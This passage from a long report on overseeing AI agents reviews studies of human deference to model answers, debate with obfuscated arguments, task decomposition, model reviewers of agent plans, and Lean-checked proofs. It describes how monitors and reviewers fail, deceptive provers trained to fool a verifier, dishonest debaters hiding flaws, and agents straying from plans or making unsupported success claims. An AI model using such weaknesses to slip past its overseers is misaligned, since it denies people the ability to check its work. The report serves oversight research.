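| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
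| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people caught far fewer of the models' mistakes. With Sonnet's candidate answers, they were right on about 280 of the items Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 500 when they worked alone. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

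Showing people alternative answers did not protect them from Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on a deception task and 16% on a task about values. This is well below chance, even though nobody told them which answer Sonnet ranked first. People probably also found Sonnet's wrong answer the most convincing.

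These are comparisons between conditions, not a randomised experiment. The researchers also chose tasks that models often fail, and the workers were not experts. For some factual questions, the model had web search when it answered alone but not when it helped people, so some of the decline may come from worse advice rather than from deference to good advice. Even so, the same pattern appeared with two models and two kinds of help.

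Shi and colleagues also kept people's answers unchanged and tried to pick the better source, person or model, for each item, for example by comparing their confidence. The independent human judgement was valuable, but nobody could tell when to use it. Across 260 combinations, the best rule for each still averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

The earlier experiments fit neither answer completely. In the trial by McAleese and colleagues, people helped judge which reported bugs were real but found few that the model had missed. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, so people were clearly contributing something. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, judges that benefited from a critic ended up within 3 points of the critic's own accuracy. They did check its claims, but the critic's ability still limited how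 well they did.

The kind of help seems to matter. People can check a genuine quotation or a pointer to a particular line for themselves, while a finished answer with reasons encourages them to accept it. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the model's verdict. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, though they did not test this.

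### What AI companies use

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* states that no leading AI company has a documented case of using scalable oversight in production. This claim holds up best for debate and amplification, and the debate experiments described here are all research trials. Whether it holds for critique depends on what counts, since most of the Microsoft developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed had used AI to review code, which is effectively critique.

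The work by McAleese and colleagues came close to production use. Their critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", but they searched existing data, which falls short of making critics part of routine training. Anthropic's auto mode is in everyday use, but it replaces the human reviewer instead of helping one. Companies publish only part of how they train and supervise their models, so a lack of documentation is weak evidence that they don't use these methods.

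*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also quotes an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, describing AI critique without a human judge. According to roon, people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier, but staff now have little choice except to ask a second copy of a model to read what the first one produced.

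## Dividing a task into parts a person can check

A second model's opinion helps a reviewer only if they can check some of it. Dividing the work may make that possible, because someone who can't judge 200 steps at once might be able to judge 20 well-chosen parts and combine those judgments.

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can assemble hard judgements from small ones, even if nobody who answers a small question understands the whole. Iterated amplification relies on this hypothesis. The researcher Beth Barnes explains on the podcast AXRP (2021) that after enough rounds of training, the latest model should answer as a large tree of people would, with each person working on one small piece.

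If every question splits into five smaller ones, four rounds of splitting produce 625 questions, so a person can usually follow only the branches that matter. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large pull request. A reviewing model flags one function as returning a wrong value. The coding model traces the function to defend it, and the dispute narrows to a call to a software library, then to whether the company runs the version that the documentation describes. A person can look that up in a minute without understanding the pull request. The answer is useful because each narrower question still bears on the original one. If the version is wrong, the function is wrong, and so is the change.

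### Summaries of summaries and graded steps

An early large test of the idea used novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge the model's work quickly without having read the book, because they only had to compare each summary with the section or summaries it was based on. The final summaries were sensible, and for about 5% of books they matched the quality of human ones.

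That figure comes from a 2021 model and is little evidence of what current models can do. The method itself can also lose details that matter only later. If the summary of chapter 2 leaves out a detail that seems trivial until chapter 30, the person judging that summary has no reason to object, and the person judging the book's summary has no way to notice.

In mathematics, a person can grade each step of a solution instead of only its final answer, a method called process supervision. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on school-level word problems. Both produced about as many right answers, but reliable reasoning required step grades or a model that imitated them. On harder problems, Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that a model trained on step grades was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers.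 They collected about 800,000 human grades of individual steps.

Mathematical solutions are unusually well suited to being checked step by step. A grader needs only the problem and the preceding lines, because a bad step usually breaks a rule of algebra. In the billing job, creating a price column with two decimals is wrong because of a price list somewhere else, not because it breaks a rule.

Since then, step grading has spread to agents, and models do much of the grading. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) cites models trained to grade the steps of web-browsing and tool-using agents, tests of how well such graders work, and research on graders that criticise too much or too little. Step grading is therefore now mainly a way for one model to train or monitor another. It reduces the number of steps people have to read but does little to help them judge the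 steps they do read.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

In 2020, Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate physics questions by breaking their arguments into smaller and smaller claims. They ran into the problem of obfuscated arguments. A debater defending a wrong answer could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The opponent knew the answer was wrong but could only say there must be a mistake somewhere.

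In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a dishonest debater claims that the product of two enormous primes is itself prime. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time, even on a powerful computer. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these ten claims is false, but neither can tell which, and dividing a range into ten smaller ones doesn't help.

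A judge who rejected every argument of this kind would also reject honest ones, which can be just as long. Checking a random sample of steps helps little when a single error can make the conclusion wrong. Suppose a judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one fatal error. If the judge checks 50 random steps and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the argument is sound rises from 50% to only 51%. If the argument could fail only through 100 or more bad steps, the same result would raise the chance above 99%.

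Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how often this happens outside such debates. But an agent's work can have the same structure without any intent to deceive. A developer may see that last month's revenue doesn't add up and be sure that one of the agent's 200 steps is wrong, but not know which.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, divides a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. The prover then has to pick a part whose estimate is too high or too low, and say which. The two models repeat this with the chosen part, and a person settles the last and smallest question.

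In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever range the prover picks, the estimate will probably be off by only 10 percentage points, or by 1 percentage point after that range is divided into ten again. The prover scores in proportion to this error, so it gains almost nothing from a flaw it cannot locate.

But an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by doubting many of its parts a little. A correct argument is sure to win only if it is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of whether most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, and each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the studies' errors are related. By contrast, an argument with 100 steps that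 must all hold has a 63% chance of failing if each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong.

The method tends to reject unstable arguments because it cannot distinguish true ones from false ones. The billing job is unstable when reviewed step by step, since one bad column is enough to spoil it. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply enough tests to make a failure unlikely, even if no single test is decisive. These tests replace a chain of steps with overlapping evidence, but they have to include prices with four decimals.

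The guarantee is a theorem about idealised debaters. A July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. The guarantee is practical only when each claim splits into a few parts, because going from three parts to ten multiplies the upper bound on the estimator's computing by about 7 million.

### Parts that are still matters of opinion

Questions about primes and physics have right answers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that dividing a fuzzy task often produces smaller fuzzy tasks. To assess whether a new AI system is safe, for example, someone may have to decide how much an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model reveals about the new system. Experts can disagree about that as much as about the overall assessment. Most proposals for scalable oversight, however, assume that one person can answer each small question correctly.

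Bowkis and colleagues argue that division is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and they consider it an open question whether this holds for safety research. That condition may be too weak. Suppose a person judges the whole correctly 70% of the time and each of five parts correctly 90% of the time. If one wrong verdict spoils the conclusion and the mistakes are independent, the person gets all five parts right only about 59% of the time. To match judging the whole, the person would need to judge each part correctly about 93% of the time.

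Combining the verdicts on the parts is also difficult. Most existing methods combine them by logic, so the conclusion holds if all the parts do. But in a safety assessment, each part yields a probability, and the person combining these has to know which parts could be wrong together, as when safety tests share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues add that comparing research papers in pairs may not reveal such links, because a group of papers can be related even when no two of them are.

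Relying on a few key papers would make the connections easier to see, but if an agent selects them, people have to trust its judgement about what matters. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking an agent to condense a body of research into a few new results, then scoring those results by how well a second, separate agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. People would have less to read, but they would still depend on the second agent's score, and the idea is untested.

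### Parts that lose the question

Dividing a task can also fail even when every part has a clear answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with paid online participants who were not experts. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered them and gave each answer a confidence score. Participants answered the subtasks that scored below 80% and could also change the model's other answers. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

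The researchers used the method on the questions where the model was least confident. Compared with people working without help, accuracy changed as follows:

| Type of question | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Understanding a long text | +25 |
| Very hard questions from many academic fields | +18 |
| Facts that people can search for | +10 |
| Detecting deception (three sets) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | −42 |

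The final test had only 122 questions across all the sets, so each figure is based on few answers. People can't account for much of the improvement on long texts, because the model gave them only 0.5% of those subtasks. It gave them 49% of the subtasks for factual searches, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that people can help by answering parts of a task.

On deception, the problem was how the model divided the task. Participants were supposed to judge whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but the model wrote subtasks about the conversation's topic. For a conversation about gardening, it wrote subtasks about gardening advice, and a participant could answer all of them perfectly without considering whether the system was deceiving anyone.

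Without help, people were fairly good at this. On one of the deception sets, they were right 83% of the time and the model 82%, the only set on which people did better. They noticed attempts to manipulate someone, while the model was better at noticing technical threats. On another set, people picked up warning signs familiar from everyday fraud. People probably notice such things by reading the whole exchange, so dividing it may have removed what they were best at noticing. Similarly, in Hossain and colleagues' example of the invoice rows, each step looked harmless and only the sequence broke the user's instructions.

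Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to preserve the purpose of the evaluation when it divides a task. Shi and colleagues did this in their larger study by having the model first state the overall objective, then explain how each subtask related to it. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points on questions about bias. But across all tasks, people still caught fewer of the model's mistakes than they did alone.

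One reason may be that the model left people little to judge. On questions about different cultures, it had already filled in answers to 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions no subtask was left blank. People were mostly reading proposed answers, which are tempting to accept. The redesign addressed the problem of keeping the question in view, but not the separate problem of leaving people to form their own judgement.

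### How much to review at once

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase and colleagues, 2019) directly tested dividing work that people can already understand. In the study, 28 developers and students reviewed a change to a small arcade game. The change was about 100 lines long, covered seven files and combined two unrelated pieces of work: new behaviour for one of the enemies, and a tidying-up of code that all the enemies shared. It contained three defects that the researchers had planted. Half the participants received the whole change in one pull request, and the other half received two, one for each piece of work.

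| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant, and with seven false alarms in all, it could still be due to chance. Participants understood the purpose of the change equally well either way. Those who received two pull requests seemed to explore the surrounding code more, which may be why they raised fewer false alarms.

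Splitting therefore didn't help people find defects here, but the change was already well under the 200 lines at which reviewers at Cisco began to find fewer defects per line, so there was little overload to relieve. An earlier study by Tao and Kim, which di Biase and colleagues set out to replicate, had found that students did review tasks better, and in about the same time, when changes were separated. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on a change of 4,000 lines, where the result would be most useful.

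Han and colleagues varied the size of the unit more precisely, though their reviewers were models. Each model read an agent's planned actions and approved or rejected them before they ran. The plans came in pairs that were identical except for the last action. In the bad version, that action might cancel another customer's order, exchange an item for one nobody had requested, or change an address the customer never mentioned, all of which the software would have accepted. The researchers kept the last action the same while changing the number of actions before it, so they could separate the effect of length from the effect of the error.

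For the main reviewing model, Llama 3.3 70B, on a retail agent's actions, the results were:

| Actions reviewed at once | Bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 42% | 35 points |
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 60 points |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| 5 | 92% | 81% | 11 points |
| 8 | 97% | 94% | 4 points |

In longer reviews, the model rejected nearly every plan, so looking only at the bad plans would make those reviews seem safer. The difference between its rejection rates for bad and good plans shows how well it could tell them apart, and a reviewer that rejects every plan scores zero. All six models that Han and colleagues tried did best when reviewing one or two actions at a time, both on the retail tasks and on a second set of tasks involving several apps.

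The shortest unit wasn't always the best. When the main model saw only a single retail action, it often flagged a nonexistent mismatch between the action and the request. Including one preceding action prevented many of these false alarms.

The trouble with long units came largely from missing information. None of the actions under review had run yet, so a model reviewing eight of them couldn't see the results of the first seven. The researchers told it not to reject a plan for that reason, but it did so more often as the units got longer. When they supplied the results of the earlier actions, rejections of good eight-action plans fell from 94% to 29%, and the difference between the rates recovered from 4 points to 49. Units of two actions still worked best. In the tasks with several apps, supplying results removed only 38% of the increase in false rejections, so missing information wasn't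 the only cause there.

People may also respond to missing information with trust rather than suspicion. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, those who saw only a short description approved most of the unsafe requests and refused few of the harmless ones. Either way, the reviewer's decision has little to do with the action itself. A person reading finished work can see what each step returned, so these findings are not a reason to limit a code review to two changes at a time.

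The position of an error in the unit also mattered. The smallest model caught every error in the last action of an eight-action plan but only 24% of those in the fourth. File order had a similar effect on human reviewers, although they missed more errors in the last file. The table above covers only errors in the last action, so it probably makes long units look better than they would be in practice.

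### Errors inside parts and between them

An error may lie inside one part, or between parts that are each fine on their own. Suppose that reviewers who read the parts separately catch 80% of the errors inside them and none of those between them, and that reviewers who read the whole catch 40% of both kinds. If *b* is the share of errors that lie between parts, reading the parts separately catches

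0.8 × (1 − *b*)

of all errors. This is more than 40% only while *b* is below one half. The last column of the table shows what happens when one person reads the parts and another, working independently, reads the whole.

| Share of errors between parts | Parts only | Whole only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 40% | 83% |
| 30% | 56% | 40% | 74% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 64% |
| 70% | 24% | 40% | 54% |

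These numbers are invented, and changing them moves the break-even point. Someone reading a large change from start to finish may be especially bad at connecting distant lines. If they caught 50% of the errors inside parts but only 10% of those between parts, splitting the change would be better as long as fewer than three-quarters of the errors were between parts.

Dividing a task more finely makes each part easier to judge, but it also creates more connections between parts where errors can occur. Suppose that with five parts, 20% of errors lie between parts and reviewers catch 70% of the rest, while with 40 parts, 60% lie between parts and reviewers catch 90% of the rest. Reviewers would then catch 56% of all errors with five parts but only 36% with 40, which is worse than not dividing the work. Checking the connections afterwards is also hard, because 40 parts form 780 pairs.

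How a task is divided can matter more than how many parts it has. If the developer divides the billing job by file, no part contains the whole rounding error. One file creates a column with two decimals, another contains a price with four, and neither looks wrong alone. If the developer divides it by type of charge, both lines are in the part about usage charges, and its reviewer has a reasonable chance of noticing the conflict.

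### What a useful division has to satisfy

Before reading any of the parts, a reviewer can ask whether the whole would be right if every part were right. The gardening subtasks fail this test, and so does a list of 40 files that each look correct. A division by type of charge comes much closer to passing, provided the list of charges is complete. Someone who knows the business should help draw up that list, because an agent that doesn't know about a kind of charge will leave it out of both the code and the list.

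Each added part is another chance for a wrong verdict, so the parts also have to be easy enough to judge to make up for this. Reviewers need whatever each part depends on, including the results of earlier steps. Someone who reviews usage charges with the code but not the price list lacks necessary information, as does a model reading eight actions that haven't run. If the agent has written "prices preserved" beside each part, reviewers should record their own verdict before they see that note. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this precaution.

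When a task has too many parts for a person to read them all, it has to be divided so that an error shows up in many of them. The billing job has one bad line among thousands, and a sample of lines will almost certainly miss it. But that line affects every customer whose price has more than two decimals. If a tenth of customers have such prices, a reviewer who compares the old and new bills of 50 randomly chosen customers has a 99% chance of including at least one affected customer. If only one customer in 1,000 has such a price, the chance is 5%, and the reviewer would have to select those customers deliberately.

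Finally, someone has to be responsible for anything the agent does that falls outside every part. The agent could delete a backup or copy customer records to the wrong place and still get every bill right. A person reviewing the bills would never see this, so the division needs another part that covers everything the agent touched but had no reason to touch.

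## Reviewing plans, requirements and proofs instead of steps

Even if someone divides a task well, people still have to read pieces of the agent's work. They could instead review something much shorter, such as a plan, a list of requirements, a set of tests, or the statement of a theorem whose proof a computer has checked. This can save a lot of reading, but the reviewer then relies on the short version matching the work. An agent can depart from a good plan, or correctly prove a theorem that doesn't establish what people needed to know.

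### Plans

Reviewing a plan replaces dozens of decisions with one, and corrections take little work because the agent hasn't changed anything yet. The reviewer needs to know the goal and roughly how a competent person would reach it, but not what each command does. By Anthropic's count, Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, but we can't tell from that figure whether they reject the right ones.

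To find out, researchers need plans with known flaws. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people an agent that handled six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. Three of its six plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the agent's actions as it carried them out, some could do both, and some could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among the 63 people who could change nothing, trust had little to do with results:

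| Task | Quality of the plan (out of 5) | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

The two groups who couldn't edit the plans were about as likely to distrust a correct plan as a flawed one (about 13% of each). The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so one of the transactions never happened.

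The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. No review of the plan would have caught this error, because the plan didn't contain it. When people could correct the agent's actions, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%.

Editing the plans did at least as much harm as good. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and average plan quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. The currency exchange, which had always failed without editing, succeeded 10% to 13% of the time with it. But among people who couldn't correct the agent later, editing cut the success rate for the alarm from 95% to 75%. People invited to edit may feel they ought to change something.

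The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and participants had little at stake beyond a bonus of five pence for each good plan or result. Developers would probably be better at judging plans for code they know. Still, the experiment shows that people can change plans often and still be unable to tell good ones from bad.

Agents also depart from their plans, abandoning about 28% of the steps they announce. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that these departures are a poor warning sign, because developers were no more likely to change the agent's code after sessions that strayed from the plan than after those that followed it. Many departures are probably sensible responses to what the agent finds while working.

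Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing the plan beside the log and marking the actions that no planned step accounts for. But the typical plan had about six steps, and the typical session had 59 actions. By their measure, 87% of what agents did appeared in no plan, so the display would mark most actions. It would need to pick out the departures that matter, such as an action that touches data the plan never mentioned.

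### Requirements and assumptions

A reviewer can use a plan to judge whether the agent is going about the task sensibly, or a list of requirements to judge what a correct result must have and whether this one has it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues listed requirements separately from assumptions. A person can write the requirements before the agent starts, while assumptions are choices the agent makes along the way that are hard to foresee.

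In the aquarium task, one requirement was that the price cover two adults and two children. One assumption was that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed that assumption when they used the ordinary trace. A list can show such assumptions to people who would not have thought to look for them.

To use the list, reviewers have to know what they want, which is usually easier than knowing how the agent should work. But people don't always know this in advance. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed differed on whether they wanted the average, highest or weekend price. Others changed their requirements once they saw what the agent had found. So a list the user approved at the start may be out of date by the end.

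Some errors are missing from the list. An agent that gives a price column two decimal places, for example, probably doesn't classify this as an assumption, so it doesn't report it. The list can also show an error with a tick beside it, as in the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, where the ticks repeated the agent's mistakes.

An independent checker can also make mistakes. In an audit described in *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), an expert checked automated verdicts on a software specification, which states what the program must do, against the program's source code. The expert judged 93 of 120 verdicts correct for the first version of the specification and 109 of 120 for the final one. At the final error rate, a list of 20 requirements would have about two wrong verdicts. The expert also found that five of 30 edits to the specification had introduced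 false claims, so requirements can get worse as a system revises them.

One remedy is to tick a requirement only when there is evidence that it was met. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish claims about actions, such as "I edited the handler", from claims about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed". A reviewer can check a claim about an action directly against the log, but can confirm a claim about an outcome only if the log records a test of that outcome, and often it doesn't. Leaving such requirements unticked would expose unsupported claims, but not tests that checked the wrong thing.

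### Tests and readable solutions

A software test pairs an input with an expected result. Passing shows only that the program produced that result for that input. To learn more, the reviewer has to ask who chose the inputs and where the expected results came from. An agent that treats all prices as having two decimals could write a test that expects a price of $0.0125 to be stored as $0.01, and its code would pass. If the expected result were instead a bill from the old system, the same input would expose the error.

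Tests can be much easier to review than code. Anyone with a price list can confirm that 100,000 requests at $0.0125 should cost $1,250, without knowing how the program calculates it. But tests don't cover inputs nobody tried or effects nobody measured.

Developers can also train models to write solutions that people find easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school-level mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They had found that training a model only for correct answers could make its solutions harder to check. So they trained a small model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions, and rewarded a larger one, the prover, for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. They also trained provers to write wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, which gave the verifier harder examples to learn from.

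As training went on, people with little time became more accurate at checking the helpful provers' solutions, even though the checker in training was a model, but less accurate at checking the deceptive provers' solutions. The training therefore made a solution easier to check only if it came from a helpful prover, and a hurried reader can't tell that from the page. The method also needs training problems with known answers. School mathematics has plenty of these, but most of the work people give to agents does not.

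For some of its 2026 mathematics, OpenAI took a different approach and supplied proofs that a computer can check.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check every step. It dates to 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Subramanian's lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe its design as a small trusted program, called the kernel, that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same rules whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable agent wrote the proof.

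The reviewer can then skip the proof and read only the final statement, the definitions it uses, and any assumptions. Lee (2026) points out in *(auto)formalization, but why* that a formal proof establishes its conclusion only relative to its axioms and assumptions.

The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to produce a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

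According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, about 5,600 of the lines behind the final statement contain the definitions that matter, or roughly one in every 7,700 lines of the project. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 43 working years to read the whole project and about 11 hours to read the definitions. In practice, the definitions must take much longer, because they describe some of the most complicated objects in algebra. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

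The work also exposed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true although its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues reached it by another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Experts had relied on the flawed proof for years, so a computer check can catch errors that long, careful human attention misses.

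OpenAI's October release shows why it matters what the computer has checked. About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew had none. But Xena reports that for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume a computer had checked the main result.

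Even when the formal theorem is the right one, its proof can differ from the written proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, so it may repair or replace a faulty step on the way. This matters a great deal to someone who plans to reuse the written argument, but little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

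Many mathematicians want to know more than whether a proof is correct. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and that a mechanical check is no substitute. This objection applies more strongly to using Lean for mathematics than to using it for overseeing agents, because a company that wants to know whether its software meets a requirement can accept a proof that is tedious to read.

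For most people, trusting a Lean proof still means trusting other people. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) calls this basically an appeal to authority. Even experts may need help running the check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend them one with 96 processor cores.

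### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, so the attempt would fail and someone would look for the reason.

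A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can still be proved. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately weakened the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean's natural numbers, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Karazoupis replaced an exact equality with such a subtraction, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. For the number 20, for example, 3 + 3 − 20 gives 0, so 3 and 3 count as a pair that sums to 20.

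All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because it proves the statement Karazoupis wrote. But 3 + 3 gives the correct sum for only one of the 999,998 even numbers.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) has useful terms for these two kinds of mistake. A specification is sound if everything it allows is something the user wants, and complete if it allows everything the user wants. For the billing job, "no customer's bill goes up" is unsound, because it allows a bill of $1,000 where $1,250 is due. "Every bill matches last month's" is incomplete, because it rules out correct bills for customers whose usage has changed. A program can't determine whether a specification is both sound and complete, since only the user knows what they want.

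A successful proof can still be some evidence that the statement is right. According to Xena, Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that its statement of the classification is correct. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But a faulty definition that let too much onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, and only a person reading the definitions would notice.

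Mistakes like these also happen by accident. In one case in *Fyan* (2026), a misplaced bracket turned a condition on the sum of five terms into a different equation, and an AI judge that compared the whole statement with the original accepted the altered version. In another, the original concerned a "two-sided ideal", an object in algebra, but Lean's term "ideal" means a one-sided ideal. A reviewer who knew the mathematics but not Lean's vocabulary could miss this.

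It is unclear how often specifications are wrong. Human review and attempted proofs found 14 wrong specifications among the 300 problems in *AuXSpec* (2026), or about 5%. Nine were found only through human review, after a computer had accepted a theorem about the wrong specification. Two had passed human review and were found only when someone tried to prove something about them. Proof and review therefore catch different errors, and using both is worth the effort.

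*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a much higher rate for another collection, with possible bugs in 80 of 161 reference specifications. AI agents flagged them, so some may be false alarms. Typical mistakes were small, such as a missing bracket or an "and" where the writer meant "if … then".

Reviewers can make the comparison more systematic. In *AIProver* (2026), a model goes through the English statement clause by clause, finding the part of the formal version that expresses each object, condition and conclusion. The model then looks for anything in the formal version that is missing from the English, such as an extra condition. A person could do the same, and the second pass would catch a theorem made easier by an added assumption.

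Models can also help find mismatches between requirements and their formal versions. *Claimcheck* (Amster, 2026) tested a method on 3,234 such pairs, and it was 8 to 10 percentage points better than a single request to a model at telling faithful versions from unfaithful ones. The method could direct a person to the doubtful cases, but someone who knows what was intended still has to decide them.

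Sometimes the checker itself is wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made Lean show a very short bogus proof of the theorem as correct. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), notes in *Lean* that people can export proofs and check them independently, which gives some protection because two programs rarely share a bug. Adding checkers doesn't catch a wrong statement, as Karazoupis's six successful checks show.

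### Software and everyday work

The same method works for programs. Ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used data compression library, and proved properties of it in Lean. According to one theorem, quoted in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. A reviewer can understand this without reading the code. But the theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged, so the reviewer would have to read the other properties the agents proved to know that the program does its job.

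In a test described on kirancodes.me, a Claude agent then attacked the program with more than 105 million test runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, an impressive result for this kind of software, but it found two bugs outside the proof. A 156-byte file marked as containing an enormous amount of data could crash the program, because nobody had verified the part that reads archive files. The other bug was in the software that every Lean program relies on.

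Neither bug contradicts any theorem, so a reviewer of verified software has to know which parts the proofs cover and what they show about them.

Programs like zlib are good candidates because many people depend on them and their requirements are exact and rarely change. In April 2026, the makers of the messaging app Signal and two partner organisations announced a project to verify Signal's protocol and the code that implements it. De Moura says Signal protects the messages of more than 100 million people.

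For the billing job, the main theorem could be one sentence saying that the new system's bill equals the old system's for every customer and every possible pattern of usage. A manager with no programming experience could approve that. The proof would fail at the price column, and the agent or a developer would find out why. But someone would first have to describe both systems and their databases in Lean, and the description could be wrong. For a one-time move, comparing last year's bills from both systems would catch the rounding error with far less work, but it would miss a mistake in a charge that no customer incurred that year.

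AI has made formal proofs much easier to write, so more software will probably come with them. It helps less with deciding what the software should do. Much everyday work also has no exact statement to prove. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a summary of 30 interviews fair or a supplier reliable. A computer can still check parts of this work, such as whether each quotation appears in the transcripts, but a person has to judge whether the quotations give a fair picture.

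## What should replace approval of every step

Plans, tests and proofs give people less to read, but a company still has to decide which actions its agents may take without asking and who is responsible for those actions. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed very different arrangements.

### Designing agents around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents wears down the skill and attention that supervision requires, or, as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". They want developers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's capabilities.

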